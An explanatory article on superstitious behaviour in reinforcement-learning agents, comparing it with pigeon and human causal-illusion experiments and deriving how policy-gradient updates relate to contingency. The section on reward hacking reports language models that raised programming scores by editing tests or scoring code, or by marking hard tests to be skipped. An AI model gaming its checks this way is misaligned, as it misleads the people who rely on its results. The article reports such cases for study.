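# Superstitious policies in reinforcement learning agents

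## What a superstitious policy is

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some situation, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. It may be a player in a video game, the controller of a robot, or a language model whose actions are the words it writes. This process does not directly check whether an action caused the reward, so an agent can learn behaviour that merely coincided with reward. Researchers have long called such behaviour superstitious.

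Take a simulated agent with a single button. On each trial it presses or does not press, and then a reward arrives with probability 80%, whatever the agent did. The button connects to nothing. At first the agent presses at random, about half the time. Suppose its first few presses all happen to precede a reward, while a couple of its first abstentions fall on unlucky trials. Training nudges pressing upwards. The agent now presses more often, so more of the later rewards arrive just after a press, and each of those can nudge pressing up again. After a while it presses nine times in ten. (How strong this drift is, and whether it corrects itself, depends on the learning rule.)

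An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in every situation, and in modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities. The button agent's whole policy is one number, the probability of pressing, which training has raised from 0.5 to 0.9. A policy is superstitious if it includes behaviour that accompanied reward in training but did not cause it.

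The definition does not require the agent to believe anything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), wrote only that a bird fed on a timer behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food. The definition also does not require bad results. The button agent collects reward on 80% of trials, the same as it would by sitting still, so the habit cannot be detected from its score.

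Measuring the contingency, written ΔP, reveals the habit. ΔP is the probability of reward when the agent takes an action minus the probability of reward when it does not.

| | Reward | No reward | Share with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Button not pressed | 80 | 20 | 80% |

With the four cells labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading across and then down,

ΔP = *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*) = 720/900 − 80/100 = 0.

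The 720 rewarded presses in that table outnumber the rewarded abstentions nine to one only because the agent pressed nine times as often. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives the same arithmetic for a useless pill. Of 100 patients who take it, 80 recover, and so do 80 of 100 who do not. People who see such records often judge that the pill works. If the agent had pressed on every trial, the bottom row would be empty and ΔP would be undefined.

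### Seeing an action and imposing it

A contingency of zero in plenty of data is good evidence that an action does nothing, but a positive contingency is much weaker evidence that it does something. For example, suppose the machine is "on" for half the trials, when it hums and pays out 90% of the time, and "off" for the other half, when it is silent and pays out 10% of the time. The button still connects to nothing, but the agent now presses it on 80% of the humming trials and 20% of the silent ones.

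Four in five presses fall on trials when the machine is on, so an observer who only keeps count will find that the probability of reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with a press and 0.26 without one. ΔP is therefore 0.48, which is a large contingency for a button that has no effect, and more trials would not change it.

If an experimenter instead tosses a coin before each trial to decide whether the agent must press or abstain, the hum no longer influences the action. Imposed presses fall equally on "on" and "off" trials, and reward follows half of the imposed presses and half of the imposed abstentions. The contingency under imposed action is therefore zero, which is correct because pressing does not affect reward.

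In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(reward | press) is the probability of reward given that someone observed a press, and P(reward | do(press)) is the probability given that someone imposed one. *The Formal Notation of Causality*, a section of an online statistics textbook, lists defining cause by the observed probability as a common mistake, since a third factor may cause both events. In these terms, superstitious behaviour is positively associated with reward in the agent's experience but does not make reward more likely when someone imposes it.

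While an agent still acts at random, its presses don't depend on the hum, so it is in effect running a randomized experiment. It loses this advantage as training makes its actions less random.

### How the training works

Language models first learn to predict text. Most then go through a stage of reinforcement learning, and where the reward comes from varies.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the outcome as a reweighting of answers the starting model could already give, with those the reward model scores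 highly becoming more frequent.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check rather than from human preferences. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The check can still have gaps.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one algorithm that uses such rewards to update the model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a single step. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, say eight, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage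 of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The usual setup assigns one number to the whole answer. If a correct solution opens with a pointless pleasantry and gets +0.58, that score applies to the pleasantry as well as the algebra.

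### Three routes to superstition

**Chance coincidence**, which made the button agent superstitious, occurs when an action and a reward happen together by luck in a limited run of experience. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes this problem in a team sports game. Every member of a team receives the same reward when any of them scores, so an agent skating in circles at the far end of the rink gets credit for a teammate's goal. The developers called this a susceptibility to superstition and increased the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. A larger batch is the natural remedy because luck averages out over more data, provided the agent keeps trying the alternatives.

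**A shared cause** does not average out. The humming machine is one instance, and Soubki and colleagues built another in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which alone sets the chance of reward. Some answers also carry an arbitrary mark, which is more common among high-quality answers. GRPO still makes the mark more common, because the policy selects whole answers, including any marks they carry. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that poor answers carried the mark more often, training suppressed the mark. They call such a property a hitchhiker trait.

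**Policy confounding** arises from the agent's own habits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates it with a maze. The agent first sees a green or purple signal, then must travel to the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching that goal and −1 for reaching the other. Once the agent has learned the task, it always sets off upwards after green and downwards after purple. From the second step on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Under this policy, the agent always receives +1 when it reaches the green goal. But if an experimenter places it there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. The correlation between location and reward did not exist while the agent moved at random. The agent created it by always taking the same path after each signal, and a patch of ice that pushes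 the agent onto the other path is enough to break it.

Policy confounding fits the definition of superstition a little loosely, because walking to the goal does earn the reward in this maze. The agent's mistake is relying on its location as a cue, which coincided with the right choice but didn't determine it.

### Reward hacking and wrong goals

Reward hacking, a better-known failure, resembles superstition from the outside. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and doing badly by the true one. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reports language models that raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. The imposed-action test distinguishes this from superstition. If a model is made to edit the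 scoring code, its score goes up, so the behaviour does cause the reward, although the designers did not want reward to be available that way.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

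The coin agent's habit differs from the button agent's because running right worked during training, while pressing the button never did anything. Running right took the agent to the coin in every training level, and an experimenter who made the agent run right in those levels would have seen reward rise. It stopped leading to the coin later, when the levels changed.

How firm that distinction is depends on how finely one describes the behaviour. Running right caused reward in training, but ending up beside the right-hand wall only accompanied it, since reaching the wall without the coin would have earned no reward. Described the second way, the agent looks superstitious. It is also unclear how far the agent has a goal at all. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a scripted player that only cycled through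 rightward moves. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. These results fit a fixed habit at least as well as a mistaken goal.

The line between superstition and reward hacking is also hard to draw. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can hack from a narrow learned habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The skip earns reward and counts as a hack if the model's code would have failed the test, but it is superstitious if the code would have passed, because skipping then changes nothing.

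Usage in the literature adds to the confusion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" as other names for the behaviour behind reward hacking, and applies all of them to reward models that credit features such as length or formatting. A reader who meets any of these terms has to check what produced the reward.

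Whether a behavior causes reward sometimes depends on what else the model can do. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice sums with four options, each accompanied by a hint from "another person", and rewarded only correct answers. If the hints are right three times in four, copying them raises the success rate of a model that can only guess from 25% to 75%, so copying causes reward. The same copying lowers reward for a model that has learned the arithmetic, as the version they trained without hints did, reaching 99%. If the hints are right only one time in four, copying does no better than guessing, and a guessing model that learned to copy them would be superstitious in the full sense.

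## Experiments with animals and people

Psychologists studied superstitious behaviour long before programmers began training agents by reward. In their basic experiment, nothing the subject does affects the reward (zero contingency). The experimenter varies how often the reward arrives, how often the subject acts, or what the subject expects. Designers of training runs for agents also set these conditions, often without meaning to.

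### Pigeons fed on a timer

Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. According to Steele's *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (2019), most descriptions of the experiment concern a version in which food came every 15 seconds and stayed available for five. Different birds developed different routines, such as walking counterclockwise, bobbing or swinging the head, and pecking. One bird made more than 10,000 responses without food before its routine died out.

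Skinner explained the routines by accidental reinforcement, the same process that made the button agent press more and more. He thought that food arriving soon after a movement was enough to reinforce it, and that almost any movement could be reinforced this way.

Skinner left many details out of his report, including the number of birds, the number of sessions and how he identified responses. He also did not report how closely each response preceded the food, although his theory depended on that timing.

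By 1971 other animal experiments had cast doubt on the theory. A raccoon that had learned to deposit a coin in exchange for food began to spend its time "washing" the coin, which delayed the food. Pigeons kept pecking a lit disc that signalled food even when researchers tried to train them not to. Accidental reinforcement does not easily explain a habit that grows even as it deprives the animal of food.

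The psychologists J. E. R. Staddon and V. L. Simmelhag therefore repeated Skinner's experiment and kept detailed records. They first watched six pigeons in sessions without food and listed activities such as preening, facing the food hopper and pecking towards the hopper wall. Then they began delivering food for two seconds at a time. All six birds spent some sessions on a fixed 12-second timer. Four also had a timer with varying intervals, and two had a schedule that required them to respond to get the food.

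The birds' behavior did not fit Skinner's account, which predicts that whatever a bird did just before food in the early sessions should become more common. For seven sessions, Bird 49 spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper. Then it abruptly switched to pecking the hopper wall, which it had not often done before, and pecking remained its main activity just before food for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made similar switches.

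Each bird settled into a regular sequence, with one set of activities soon after food and another from about halfway through the interval until the next delivery. Staddon and Simmelhag argued that when food is due soon, a hungry animal shows food-related behaviour, and that its form depends on the species, the individual's past and the cage. When food is unlikely, they argued, an evolved mechanism switches the animal to its other needs. This account also fits the finding that animals on food schedules often drink far more water than they need between deliveries.

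This re-examination supports Skinner's observation that pigeons fall into fixed routines when given free food, but not his explanation, because coincidence in time did not determine which activity ended up next to the food. A study of six birds cannot rule out that coincidence sometimes strengthens behaviour, but it does show that a routine under free reward is poor evidence of accidental reinforcement. The same caution applies to artificial agents. A neural network has tendencies before it receives any reward, especially if it has already learned to imitate human text, so a habit is weak evidence of accidental reinforcement unless the network is compared with a copy that was not exposed to the coincidence.

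### The button and the light

Experimenters can ask people what caused a reward. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students judge how much control a button gave them over a green light. In some conditions the button did nothing. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) recounts that students with a useless button overestimated their control more when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each participant chose whether to press the button on each of 40 trials before giving a judgement.

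Researchers call a false belief of this kind a causal illusion. The illusion tends to grow as the outcome becomes more frequent (the outcome-density effect) and as the person acts more often (the action-density effect). Many papers call the second effect the cue-density or cause-density effect, because the supposed cause need not be the person's own action.

Shankar and colleagues measured both effects in the same 85 people. Each participant played a doctor and viewed the records of 40 patients at a time, some of whom took a drug that made no difference to recovery. In one session, half the patients took the drug, and the recovery rate was either 20% or 80%. In the other session, half the patients recovered, and the share who took the drug was either 20% or 80%. Participants then rated the drug from 0 (not effective at all, which was always the correct answer) to 100 (perfectly effective).

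| What varied | Mean rating at 20% | Mean rating at 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 18.6 | 43.7 | 25.1 |
| Share of patients taking the drug | 31.3 | 43.5 | 12.2 |

The recovery rate changed ratings by about twice as many points as drug use did, and by nearly three times as much relative to the spread of people's answers. The effect of drug use was also less stable, and was too small to distinguish from chance among people who encountered that condition in their second session, at least three days after the first.

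Neither the number of treated patients who recovered nor their recovery rate explains how people rated the drug. Four treated patients recovered in each of the 20% blocks, so someone who only counted these patients would have given the two blocks equal ratings, but the ratings differed by almost 13 points. In each of the 80% blocks, 16 treated patients recovered. This was 80% of the treated patients in one block and 50% in the other, yet people rated the drug almost identically in both.

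In two further experiments, with 96 and 97 participants, Shankar and colleagues sometimes showed the recovery before the treatment. Both density effects remained about the same size.

The outcome-density effect also appears when outcomes are noisy. Chow and colleagues gave each fictitious patient a recovery score between 0 and 100 instead of a yes or no. In their first experiment, 112 people saw scores that were either fixed at 20 and 80 or scattered around those values. The drug was useless throughout, but people rated it higher when most scores were high, and the scatter made little difference. *Causal illusions in the classroom* lists other conditions in which researchers have found the effect, including a task with one trial a day for 24 days and tasks in which the action makes the outcome less likely.

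The size of the illusion is harder to measure, partly because of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, people can't report a belief that a drug does harm, and the correct answer, 0, is at the extreme end, which many people avoid. Someone who answers at random will average 50. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, tested the effect of the scale by showing 119 people a light and an electric shock over 32 trials. In one condition, the light was on in 75% of trials, and the shock followed 75% of the time whether the light was on or off. People using the 0 to 100 scale gave the light an average rating of 56.8 as a cause of shock. People whose scale ran from −100 (prevents shock) to +100 (causes shock) gave it 39.3. When the light and shock each occurred half the time, the averages were 43.0 and 17.0.

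So the illusion is real, but the usual scale exaggerates it, and by more when the events are less frequent. Going from 75% to 50% lowered the average by 14 points on the usual scale and 22 points on the two-directional one, which suggests that the usual scale understates density effects. However, Ng and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which a two-directional scale made people less sensitive to how often the outcome occurred.

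People's expectations about how often an outcome occurs by itself also affect the illusion. If three in ten patients recover after taking a new drug, the drug looks useless against flu and impressive against cancer, because people know how often each disease clears up untreated. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, use this example and test the idea with an unfamiliar story about alien eggs. Participants could spray each of 50 eggs with a chemical that was supposed to cause a mutation. The chemical had no effect, and 70% of the eggs mutated anyway. Participants who had first watched 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which mutated, rated the chemical at 33.1 out of 100, compared with 50.6 for those who had not.

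In a second experiment, only 30% of the eggs mutated, and the preview had the opposite effect. People who had seen 6 of 20 untreated eggs mutate rated the chemical at 32.2, compared with 23.9 for people without a preview. Those without a preview guessed that about 40 eggs in 100 would mutate, which could explain both results. In the first experiment, more eggs mutated than they had guessed, so they could credit the extra mutations to the chemical. In the second, fewer eggs mutated than they had guessed, so there were no extra mutations to explain. Many learning algorithms similarly subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward they receive.

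It is unclear what calculation people are making. Blanco and Matute also asked how many eggs in 100 would mutate with and without the chemical. The two answers were usually close, and the gap between them did not predict how effective people thought the chemical was. Ng and colleagues did find such a correlation, of about 0.46. But in their experiment with equal frequencies, people estimated 53 shocks per 100 trials with the light on and 47 with it off, which is nearly correct, and they still rated the light as a cause. Apparently a learner can estimate the probabilities roughly correctly and draw the wrong causal conclusion from them.

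### Acting often

Fernando Blanco, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo tested the two density effects together in one experiment in 2013. They set the probability of the possible cause to 0.8 or 0.2 and the probability of the outcome to 0.8 or 0.2, giving four groups, all with zero contingency. According to Shankar and colleagues' summary of the results, people gave higher ratings when the outcome was frequent, regardless of how frequent the cause was. A frequent cause raised ratings only when the outcome was also frequent, and then only slightly. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters replaced the medical story with geometrical figures. The study was small, with 27 people in each group, but Shankar and colleagues also found in larger experiments that the outcome's frequency had more influence than the cause's.

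Blanco and Matute's egg experiments found a similar pattern. Among participants without a preview, those who sprayed more often had a stronger belief that the chemical worked when 70% of eggs mutated, but this relationship was not reliable when 30% did. If this carries over to agents, superstition is a concern mainly when an agent takes an action often and the environment rewards the agent often.

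People who act often usually have a stake in the result, so personal involvement, rather than frequent action, could cause the illusion. To separate the two, Matute and colleagues used a yoked design, which paired each active participant with a passive partner. The active participant decided which patients received a useless drug, and the partner watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries without making any decisions. Both groups developed similar illusions.

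In a follow-up experiment, half the participants tried to heal patients while the other half watched a copy of the screen in the next cubicle. The experimenters also controlled how often the drug was used by giving some active participants a large supply and others a small one. The frequency of use affected ratings more than involvement did. Matute and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had often confused involvement with acting more, but they do not rule out that involvement sometimes matters.

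They apply the same reasoning to Alloy and Abramson's best-known finding, that depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than other students. Depressed people tend to act less, so they experience fewer coincidences between action and outcome, which explains at least part of their accuracy.

The drawbacks of an action can affect how strongly people believe it works, because they change how often people take it. In another experiment from the same group, participants chose whether to give patients a useless drug, which always caused side effects for some participants and never did for others. Participants whose drug had no side effects used it more and believed in it more. This can become a cycle, since people use a remedy more when they think it works, and they think it works better when they use it more.

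Instructions can break this circle. People who are trying to produce an outcome act on most trials, whereas people told to find out whether they have any control, and to act about half the time, usually judge a zero contingency correctly. (Acting half the time has a price when the action really does earn reward.)

Longer experience corrects the false belief less reliably. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, re-analysed data from 75 people who judged a useless drug over 288 patients, rating it after every block of 48. In each block, 36 patients took the drug and 36 recovered, with no connection between the two. A clustering algorithm put 59% of participants in a group whose ratings stayed high and 41% in a group whose ratings fell. The algorithm cannot return a single group, so it may have split a continuous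 range rather than found two kinds of people. However, the researchers found the same pattern in two further studies. In the second, people whose ratings had fallen also gave the drug less often when they could later choose whether to give it.

Even the partial improvement may have come from the questions the experimenters asked after each block. They asked how many patients would recover with and without the drug, which may have prompted people to compare the two. Another group saw all 288 patients and answered only at the end. Their illusion was about as strong as the first group's had been after 48 patients, so the extra evidence had done little by itself.

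### Rare actions

If frequent action strengthens the illusion, rare action should weaken it. Rare action could even reverse the illusion, leading the person to believe that a harmless action prevents the reward. Most published experiments could not have detected this belief because their rating scales started at zero. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, a drug that only one patient in five took still received an average rating of 31.3, but the scale biases ratings upward. Ng and colleagues describe a study in which the cause and the outcome each occurred on 20% of trials. People showed a positive illusion on the usual scale, but the illusion disappeared in a follow-up that used a two-directional scale.

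In that study both events were rare. When an agent that receives frequent reward tries something unusual, only the action is rare, and one psychological theory predicts a negative illusion in this case. The theory concerns pseudocontingencies, which people infer from how common two things are, without tracking how often they occur together. For example, if most patients improve, people infer that treatment X helps when most patients take it and that it does harm when few do.

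Klaus Fiedler and Peter Freytag demonstrated the effect in 2004. In one experiment, people learned that test result X was common in a blue group and uncommon in a green group. Later they learned that good outcomes were also common in the blue group and uncommon in the green group. The participants concluded that X went with good outcomes in both groups, although the true contingency was negative.

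Vogel, Ingendahl and McCaughey (2022), in *Pseudocontingencies*, tested all four combinations of common and rare. In their first experiment, 50 people saw lists of patients with four diseases, 12 patients for each. One set of lists gave each patient's treatment, X or Y, and a later set gave each patient's result. The participants then estimated how likely a patient was to improve on each treatment. The second experiment used the same frequencies in a story about two politicians' answers to a survey. Vogel and colleagues compared the estimates with a rule based only on base rates:

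predicted contingency = log₁₀(number with X / number with Y) × log₁₀(number improved / number not improved)

If 9 of 12 patients take X and 9 of 12 improve, the rule gives log₁₀ 3 × log₁₀ 3, or about +0.23. If only 3 take X, the first logarithm becomes negative and the rule gives −0.23.

| Treatment X | Improvement | True ΔP | Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | −0.33 | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
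| Common | Rare | +0.33 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Rare | Common | +0.33 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Rare | Rare | −0.33 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Overall, the estimates follow the rule rather than the true contingency. In the third row, which represents a rare action in a generous environment, they were close to zero. People did not think the rare treatment was harmful, but they missed its real benefit. All three patients who took the rare treatment improved, compared with six of the nine who took the alternative.

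The design limits what this implies for an agent, because participants saw treatments and results in separate lists, while an agent receives each reward with a record of the preceding action. Vogel and colleagues note that people rely less on base rates when they see treatments and results together. However, the choice between treatments X and Y is more like an agent's choice between two actions than the usual comparison between a drug and no drug is.

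Relying on base rates is reasonable when no other information is available. For example, if 3 of 12 patients take X and 9 of 12 improve, the true contingency between X and improvement can be anywhere from −1 to +0.33, so most of the possible range is negative.

Research on stereotypes has produced a similar result. David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed in 1976 that people tend to associate a small group with rare behaviour even when the behaviour is equally common in a large group. They called this an illusory correlation and suggested that a rare behaviour by a member of a small group attracts extra attention. *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello, 2019) instead treats the association as a reasonable response to samples of different sizes.

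Suppose 8 of 24 people in the large group behave badly, and 4 of 12 in the small one, so the rate in both is one in three. An observer who initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should estimate (8 + 1)/(24 + 2) = 0.346 for the large group and (4 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 0.357 for the small one. The estimate for the small group stays closer to the initial estimate of one half because it is based on fewer people. An agent that estimates reward this way will undervalue a rarely tried action when reward is frequent and overvalue it when reward is rare.

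People make the first of these errors to a much greater degree than the arithmetic predicts. In the 75% experiment by Ng and colleagues, the light was off in only 8 of 32 trials. Participants estimated 71.5 shocks per 100 trials with the light on and 44.8 with it off, when the true figure was 75 for both. A learner that started with no idea of the rate would estimate about 73 and 70. The large underestimate disappeared when the light was on and off equally often. So there is little evidence for an outright negative illusion about rare actions, but people do seem to underestimate how often a common outcome follows the rarer alternative.

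### A bias towards "I did it"

A person who wrongly claims to have caused something may be unable to tell cause from coincidence, or may be fairly good at it but say "cause" when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by measuring discriminability, which is how well someone tells cause from coincidence, and bias, which is how readily they give one answer.

Peter Killeen applied the theory to pigeons. A peck on the central key sometimes lit up two side keys, and sometimes the side keys lit up by themselves. The bird then pecked one side key to report that it had caused the lights, or the other to report that it had not. The birds were right about 80% of the time. When correctly reporting that they had caused the lights earned a larger reward, they gave that report more often.

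Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, adapted the task for 371 students, who clicked on a yellow circle for one to three seconds. They then gained ten points, lost ten points or saw no change. In half the trials their next click caused this result, and in the other half the computer caused it regardless of what they did. The students then chose a purple circle for "I did it" or an orange one for "I didn't do it", and learned whether they were right.

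The researchers calculated discriminability (log *d*) and bias (log *b*) from each student's answers:

log *d* = ½ log₁₀(odds of a correct answer when the click was the cause × odds of a correct answer when it was not)

log *b* = ½ log₁₀(odds of "I did it" when the click was the cause × odds of "I did it" when it was not)

For example, a student who correctly judges 85% of the events they caused and 75% of those they did not cause has a log *d* of 0.62 and a log *b* of +0.14. Swapping the two percentages leaves log *d* the same but changes log *b* to −0.14.

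The students also reached about 80% accuracy. They identified the cause of gains, losses and unchanged scores about equally well, but were more likely to say "I did it" after gains. The more accurate half of the students had the stronger bias towards "I did it", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bias comes from being unable to tell which results they caused.

Students who clicked during more of the computer-triggered trials also misjudged more of them. This looks like an action-density effect, but part of it is trivial, because a student who did not click at all can be sure they did not cause the result.

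Gomes-Ng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a chemical helped bacteria to survive. When survival was more frequent, people reported a causal link more often but were no worse at detecting one. The outcome-density effect may therefore be largely a change in how willing people are to report a link. Only a handful of studies have separated this willingness from the ability to detect a link. In the task with the yellow circle, half of the events depended on the student's clicks, so it is not a zero-contingency experiment.

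A readiness to see causes can be useful if missing a real one is costly. Gomes-Ng and colleagues give the example of leaves rustling overhead. An animal that wrongly takes the sound for a predator loses little, while one that wrongly ignores it may die. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko developed this argument mathematically in 2009. In its simplest form, responding to a sign pays whenever

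*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the sign is genuine, *b* is the benefit of responding if it is, and *c* is the cost of responding. If one rustle in 50 comes from a predator, and escaping is worth 100 times the cost of running away, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The animal should run every time, even though 49 of every 50 escapes are unnecessary.

Running from rustles is not superstitious by the definition used here, because the policy as a whole improves the animal's chances. Foster and Kokko get closer to true superstition by considering animals that cannot tell similar events apart. Such an animal may do best to respond to a whole class of events, including some that never signal danger. The argument supports only habits whose drawbacks are small compared with their possible benefits. For an artificial agent, the reward function sets the penalty for an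 unnecessary action. That penalty is often zero, so the reward does not discourage the habit.

### Predictions for a learning algorithm

People in these experiments mostly gave ratings, while an agent reveals its judgement mainly through what it does. (A language model can do both.) A fair comparison therefore fixes the contingency at zero and records how likely the agent becomes to take the useless action, along with its estimate of the resulting reward if it makes one. If agents resemble people, the following should hold:

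- **Frequent reward:** The agent takes a useless action more often when reward arrives on 80% of trials than when it arrives on 20%.
- **Frequent action:** An agent that starts out taking the useless action often ends up valuing it more than one that starts out taking it rarely. This effect is smaller than that of frequent reward, and shows up mainly when reward is frequent.
- **Rare action:** When reward is frequent, the agent undervalues whichever action it has seldom tried. When reward is rare, it overvalues that action. The human evidence is weaker here than for the two density effects.
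- **Yoked experience:** An agent that learns from a recording of another agent's actions and rewards values the useless action about as much as the agent that made the recording.
- **Expected reward:** Giving the agent an accurate estimate of the reward base rate before training weakens the superstition when reward is frequent. An estimate that is too low strengthens it.
- **Noisy reward:** Random variation in the size of each reward makes little difference if the average stays the same.
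- **Longer training:** More experience of the same kind does not reliably remove the habit, unless something makes the agent compare what happens with and without the action.

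## Why learning rules strengthen behaviour that only accompanies reward

GRPO belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The button agent needs only one parameter, its preference for pressing, written θ. Its probability of pressing is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a preference of 0 means pressing half the time and a preference of 2.2 means pressing 90% of the time. After each trial, the simplest policy gradient rule changes the preference by

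Δθ = α × (*R* − *b*) × (*A* − *p*).

α is the step size, *R* the reward and *b* the baseline. *A* is 1 if the agent pressed and 0 if it did not.

The last factor corrects for how often the agent presses. At *p* = 0.9, it is +0.1 for a press and −0.9 for an abstention. In the table of 1,000 trials at the start, 720 presses and 80 abstentions were rewarded. With a step size of 1, a baseline of 0 and *p* held at 0.9, the rewarded presses raise the preference by 720 × 0.1 = 72 in total and the rewarded abstentions lower it by 80 × 0.9 = 72, so the two cancel even though rewarded presses outnumber rewarded abstentions nine to one.

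The same cancellation holds in general. Let *q*₁ be the probability of reward after a press and *q*₀ the probability after an abstention. The agent presses with probability *p* and abstains with probability 1 − *p*, so the average change is

E[Δθ] = α × [*p*(1 − *p*)(*q*₁ − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*p*(*q*₀ − *b*)]
= α × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The baseline cancels out, and *q*₁ − *q*₀ is the contingency, ΔP. A policy gradient agent's average update is therefore proportional to the contingency, and it is zero if the button does nothing. The same holds for GRPO's advantages, because GRPO computes them from the rewards alone, and in this case the rewards carry no information about the button.

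Chance coincidence therefore makes the agent's preference drift without favouring superstition. The drift is as likely to start towards never pressing as towards always pressing.

### How far luck can carry a preference

When reward is independent of the action, the average of Δθ is zero, so its variance is simply the average of its square. Independence also lets the two factors separate:

Var(Δθ) = α² × E[(*R* − *b*)²] × E[(*A* − *p*)²]
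= α² × E[(*R* − *b*)²] × *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the machine gives a reward on 80% of trials, the baseline is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1. The average of (*R* − *b*)² is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. At *p* = 0.5, one step has a variance of 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The typical total movement from independent steps grows with the square root of their number, so if the variance stayed the same, 10,000 trials would typically move the preference about 2 from where it began, to a pressing rate of 12% or 88%. In practice it takes longer, because the variance falls as the agent comes to favour one action. With no baseline, the average of (*R* − *b*)² is 0.8, and chance moves the preference equally far in a fifth as many trials.

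The fall in variance also makes a habit last. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for an undecided agent and about 0.01 for one that presses 99% of the time, so a preference that has drifted to an extreme changes slowly. The agent also collects little evidence against the habit, because it abstains on only one trial in a hundred. Under GRPO the effect is stronger. If all eight answers in a group share a habit, their advantages add up to zero, so the group has no direct effect on the habit. When 99% of answers have the habit, this happens in 92% of groups.

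Under the simple rule, the preference eventually returns to its starting point, as a fair random walk does. The baseline and the way the algorithm scales its steps determine whether the agent keeps sampling the alternative long enough for this to happen.

A machine that gives a reward of 1 on every trial, and an agent that has a step size of 1 and presses 90% of the time, illustrate the effect of the baseline.

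| Baseline | Change after a press (90% of trials) | Change after an abstention (10%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

Baselines of 0 and 2 give updates with the same average and variance but produce different behaviour. With a baseline of 0, the agent's usual action gets stronger on most trials, and only an occasional abstention reverses this. With a baseline of 2, each press makes the next press slightly less likely, which sends the agent back to the alternative. Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing variance until *Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to this effect on behaviour. The paper showed that a low baseline makes a policy "committal" and a high one non-committal, and that the choice can determine whether an algorithm ever finds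 the best action.

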